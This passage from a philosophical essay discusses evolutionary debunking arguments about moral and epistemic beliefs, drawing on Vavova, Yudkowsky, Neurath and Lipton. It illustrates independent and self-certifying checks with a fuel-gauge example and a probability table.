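Both principles count a reason as good only if it is independent of the beliefs in doubt. Vavova accepts only the second principle. Nobody has an independent reason to think that the senses as a whole are right, because nothing is left to judge them by once we set aside everything we have learned through them. The first principle would therefore require everyone to give up almost everything they believe, even if humans had never evolved, so the argument would not need its claims about evolution. The second principle requires the debunker to show that something has gone wrong. If an optometrist shows you that you failed a colour test, you have a reason to distrust your colour vision, and you can't answer by pointing to a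 chair and saying that it is blue and looks blue to you. You have no such reason if a stranger merely asks you to prove, without using your eyes, that you see colours correctly.

Showing that a whole class of beliefs is mistaken is harder than it looks. In *The Limits of Rational Belief Revision*, Vavova imagines two sealed boxes and asks how likely it is that they contain the same sort of thing. Someone who knows nothing about the contents can't say. A debunker who claims that evolution led people away from the moral truth is likewise comparing two sets of beliefs, those that helped our ancestors and those that are true, and needs to know something about both. For example, distrusting people who looked different may once have been useful, but discriminating against them is wrong. The claim that it is wrong is itself a moral belief. If the debunker may rely on such beliefs, everyone else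 may too, and they can use them to correct their other moral beliefs. Without relying on any, the debunker has no way to tell whether evolution led people away from the moral truth.

Roxanne's gauge is a problem for this position. She has no reason to think it is wrong, but once she realises that she never had a reason to think it right, she would be foolish to drive into a desert because it reads "full". Vavova could answer that Roxanne knows gauges sometimes break and could put a stick in the tank. Her failure to check counts against her because she could have checked, whereas nobody can check all their senses at once without using any of them. This is a good answer to someone who doubts everything, but in giving it Vavova would concede that lacking a reason to trust a source sometimes matters.

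Now suppose a mechanic tells Roxanne that the needle is painted on. The reading is no longer evidence of anything, and she can see this without knowing how much fuel she has. The star-gazer is in a similar position if truth would have seemed valuable to him whether or not it was. Vavova discusses a related example in which someone decides who the nineteenth American president was by drawing a name from a hat containing all 45. She agrees that the person is probably wrong, but says we know this only because we already know that the draw has no connection with who was president. A debunker would have to know something about values to say that evolution has no connection with what is valuable.

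She is right that the debunker can't work out how likely the star-gazer is to be wrong. A fuel gauge with a painted needle is usually wrong because the amount of fuel changes, but if truth has value, that value presumably doesn't change. Still, like the man who learned that his clock had stopped, the star-gazer may have lost his only evidence. If so, he should suspend judgement. This is no reason to doubt eyesight, because what people see changes with what is in front of them.

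### Throwing away the ladder

Some debunking arguments seem to defeat themselves. Vavova, like defenders of the companions-in-guilt reply, holds that a debunker who discredits all our beliefs about reasons for belief also discredits her own argument.

The debunker may reply that she does not accept the sceptical conclusion herself. She argues that we should give up realism about reasons because, together with biology, it leads to that absurd conclusion. Vavova answers that the debunker must still show that the conclusion follows, by giving realists a reason they can recognise as good. If realists may rely on their beliefs about reasons to recognise it, they may also rely on those beliefs in reply.

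An older defence comes from Sextus Empiricus, a Greek sceptic of around the second century AD, who compared the sceptic's argument to a ladder that a person climbs and then kicks away. A person can use reasoning to discover that some set of assumptions is inconsistent, and then stop accepting one of them. But the inconsistency does not show which assumption is wrong. Someone who gives up the assumption that reasoning can be trusted has no grounds left for thinking that it was the right one to give up. Sextus could accept this, since he wanted to stop holding opinions on such questions, not to prove that nobody knows anything. A debunker who wants us to accept a conclusion can't use this defence.

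Narrower debunking arguments face a different problem, which the philosopher Regina Rini raised in 2016. Suppose a psychologist finds that physical contact upsets people, and that this is why they think pushing a man in front of a trolley is worse than diverting the trolley. To debunk their judgement, the psychologist has to add that physical contact makes no moral difference. But this is also a moral judgement with its own psychological cause. To rely on it, the psychologist would need a further judgement that this cause is a good one, and so on without end.

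The regress is unavoidable only if every judgement is suspect until someone has shown it to be reliable. On Vavova's view, the psychologist can stop at a judgement that nobody has a reason to doubt, and reconsider it if someone later finds one. This allows people to debunk some moral judgements by relying on others, but not to debunk them all.

*Defending Moral Judgment* suggests another reason why sweeping arguments fail. Some influences on moral judgement, such as the exact wording of a question, are clearly bad but make too little difference to discredit many beliefs. Others, such as quick emotional reactions, are behind a great many beliefs but are not bad in general. Natural selection may not be an influence on individuals in the required sense. According to *The Real Problem with Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, it explains why certain beliefs are common but not how each person came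 to hold them.

### Examining a mind with the mind one has

In *Where Recursive Justification Hits Bottom*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on rationality and artificial intelligence, argues that we don't have to accept any assumptions on faith, even if we can't step outside our own minds. He takes the example of expecting the sun to rise tomorrow. It has risen on thousands of days, but that is a reason to expect it tomorrow only if the future will be like the past, and he believes this because the assumption has worked before. He admits that this reasoning is circular. But he distinguishes between declaring an assumption beyond question and continuing to question it with the only intelligence he has, even though that intelligence depends on the assumption.

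Evolution is part of Yudkowsky's loop. He sees it as a reason to doubt his brain, which evolved for life on the savanna, not for mathematics. He also sees it as a reason to think his brain could work, because selection would soon have eliminated creatures that learned nothing from experience.

He illustrates the difference between a good loop and a bad one with a sheet of paper on which someone has written that everything on the paper is true and that a helium atom weighs 20 grams. The two statements support each other, but nothing connects the ink with any helium. If such a paper could be trusted, people could learn all about the universe in a room with the blinds drawn. By contrast, when people examine how their eyes work, they find that light travels from objects into the eye, which explains how their beliefs could come to match the objects. They use their eyes to find this out, but the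 examination might have had a different result.

Yudkowsky's position resembles an image from the Austrian philosopher Otto Neurath, who compared people revising their knowledge to sailors who have to rebuild their ship on the open sea and can never put it in dry dock. The sailors can replace any plank while they stand on the others, but they can't replace all of them at once. Yudkowsky observes that people lose their religion in much this way. They notice that nobody answers their prayers while they still believe, rather than first emptying their minds and then judging their faith.

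Neurath's image explains why people need not start from nothing, but not how a sound ship differs from one whose planks merely fit together. Yudkowsky adds that people's beliefs should include a plausible account of how their minds came to be right. This requirement rules out the sheet of paper, but perhaps not every mistaken mind. He imagines creatures who think that the more often something has happened, the less likely it is to happen again. When someone asks why they keep using a rule that always fails, they answer that it has never worked before, which is a good answer by their own standards.

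Their rule isn't always a bad one, either. Suppose someone draws nine balls from an urn, three red and six white. If the urn's maker picked the proportion of red balls at random, and the proportion stays the same, Yudkowsky calculates that the chance of red on the next draw is 4/11, because most of the balls so far were white. But if the urn started with ten balls of each colour, and nobody puts the drawn balls back, seven of the remaining eleven are red, so the next ball is more likely to be red. Which rule works depends on what the world is like, and people have to use some rule to learn what it is like.

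Yudkowsky replies that natural selection did not produce human minds at random, so they are unlikely to resemble these creatures' minds. This will convince only people who already learn from experience. He accepts this limit when he says that no argument can be explained to a rock. His position therefore does not refute the sceptic, but it gives people who already trust their minds to some extent a way to improve them. How much they can improve depends on whether their checks could show that their minds are unreliable.

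### Checks that could have failed

The philosopher Peter Lipton, whose work Vlerick and Broadbent use, calls a test self-certifying if the method being tested guarantees a favourable result. Someone who judges a thermometer by its own past readings, as Roxanne judges her gauge, is bound to find it accurate. Comparing it with other thermometers is a good test because it could show that the thermometer is wrong. As Lipton puts it, "if the conclusion had not been true, you would have noticed".

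A pilot in thick cloud can feel certain that the plane is flying level while it is actually turning, because the balance organs in the inner ear stop responding to a slow, steady turn. The instruments show the turn, and the pilot can confirm it by seeing whether the compass heading keeps changing and whether the other instruments agree. This check relies on eyesight rather than balance, so it can reveal that the sense of balance is wrong. People can test their eyes against their ears or hands in the same way. They can test each sense like this, though not all of them at once, because every test has to use at least one sense.

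A check can count against a sense even when it relies on that same sense. The lines in the Müller-Lyer illusion look unequal, but people can see with a ruler that they are equal. This argument against trusting the first look is epistemically circular, since it relies on eyesight, but it is not self-certifying. The same is true of Alston's goldfinch example, because the second person to look out of the window might see a sparrow.

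Predictions test several faculties together. To predict an eclipse to the minute, astronomers rely on observations, written records and arithmetic. If any of these were badly wrong, the eclipse would probably not happen when predicted. A failed prediction does not show which of them was wrong, so astronomers have to check them one by one.

Checks like these are better at finding random faults than systematic ones. The philosopher Alvin Goldman pointed out that if eyesight went wrong at random, people would notice, because their beliefs would constantly conflict. If it went wrong systematically, their beliefs might fit together perfectly and still be false. A second source of information therefore helps most if it does not share the faults of the first.

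Suppose, with invented figures, that Roxanne needs half a tank to cross the desert. Before she checks, there is an even chance that she has it. Her gauge is right 80 per cent of the time, whether or not there is enough fuel. She also asks a friend to check with a measuring stick, which is right 80 per cent of the time too, and whose errors are independent of the gauge's. But sometimes the friend doesn't use the stick and just repeats the gauge's reading. The table shows what would happen on 1,000 such trips, 500 with enough fuel and 500 without.

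| How often the friend uses the stick | Gauge and friend both report enough, and there is | Both report enough, and there is not | Chance of enough fuel when both report it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 320 | 20 | 94 per cent |
| Half the time | 360 | 60 | 86 per cent |
| One time in ten | 392 | 92 | 81 per cent |
| Never | 400 | 100 | 80 per cent |

In the first row, the gauge shows enough fuel on 400 of the 500 good trips, and the stick also shows enough on 320 of those. On the 500 bad trips, the gauge shows enough 100 times, and the stick does too on 20 of those. So when both show enough, they are right 320 times out of 340. In the last row, the friend's agreement gives Roxanne no more reason to trust the gauge than she had with the gauge alone.

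More friends do not help if they all read the same gauge. Even if ten of them agreed, she would still have a one in five chance of being stranded. If ten sources were each right 80 per cent of the time, made their mistakes independently and all agreed, that chance would fall to about one in a million. For the same reason, the fact that everyone sees the Müller-Lyer lines as unequal is poor evidence that they are. Everyone has inherited the same kind of eyes and brain, so measuring the lines with a ruler gives better evidence than asking a thousand more people.

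Roxanne can also learn from how often her friend's reports differ from the gauge. If the friend always used the stick, they would differ on about 320 trips out of 1,000. If they never differ, either the stick and the gauge are both much more accurate than she thought or the friend is copying the gauge. She can find out which by watching the friend.

Our evolved senses are partly independent. Eyes respond to light and hands to pressure, so there is no obvious reason for both to be wrong in the same way about the shape of a cup. But the same brain interprets both, and nobody can rule out a fault that affects every sense, instrument reading and piece of reasoning alike. Plantinga's argument is about a fault of this kind. No check can detect it, but its possibility means only that we lack proof that we are right, and by Vavova's principle that is no reason to give up our beliefs.

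### Does wanting the truth help?

Roxanne could have checked the fuel level with a stick at any time. If she never does, she will probably learn whether her gauge is accurate when the car runs out of fuel. Most errors about the stars have no such consequences, so people discover them only if somebody wants to know. Vlerick and Broadbent think that aiming at truth allows people to question their own common sense, and Papineau thinks that it leads them to replace their innate methods with better ones. People who want truth only when it is useful have little reason to check their beliefs about subjects with no practical use.

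The checks work the same way wherever our desire for truth came from. The stick shows the same level whether Roxanne uses it out of curiosity or because she is afraid of the desert. So even if evolution undermines the belief that truth is valuable for its own sake, it does not undermine what people have found out because they valued truth.

Wanting the truth is not evidence of having found it. Thomas Reid observed that it would be ridiculous to try to find out whether a man was honest by asking him, since he would give the same answer either way. Someone who trusts his own judgement because he cares about getting things right makes a similar mistake. Two astronomers who disagree about the distance to a star may care equally about the truth, but at least one of them is wrong.

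The desire can also make people feel they have checked more than they have. Someone who asks ten friends for their opinion may feel thorough even if all ten got it from the same book. People may also check only the answers they dislike. Suppose a researcher has 100 results, of which five wrongly support her theory and five wrongly count against it. She rechecks every result that counts against the theory and corrects those five errors. Her results are now more accurate, but all the remaining errors favour her theory. She would do better to recheck all the results, or to give the results that support her theory to a rival who hopes she is wrong.
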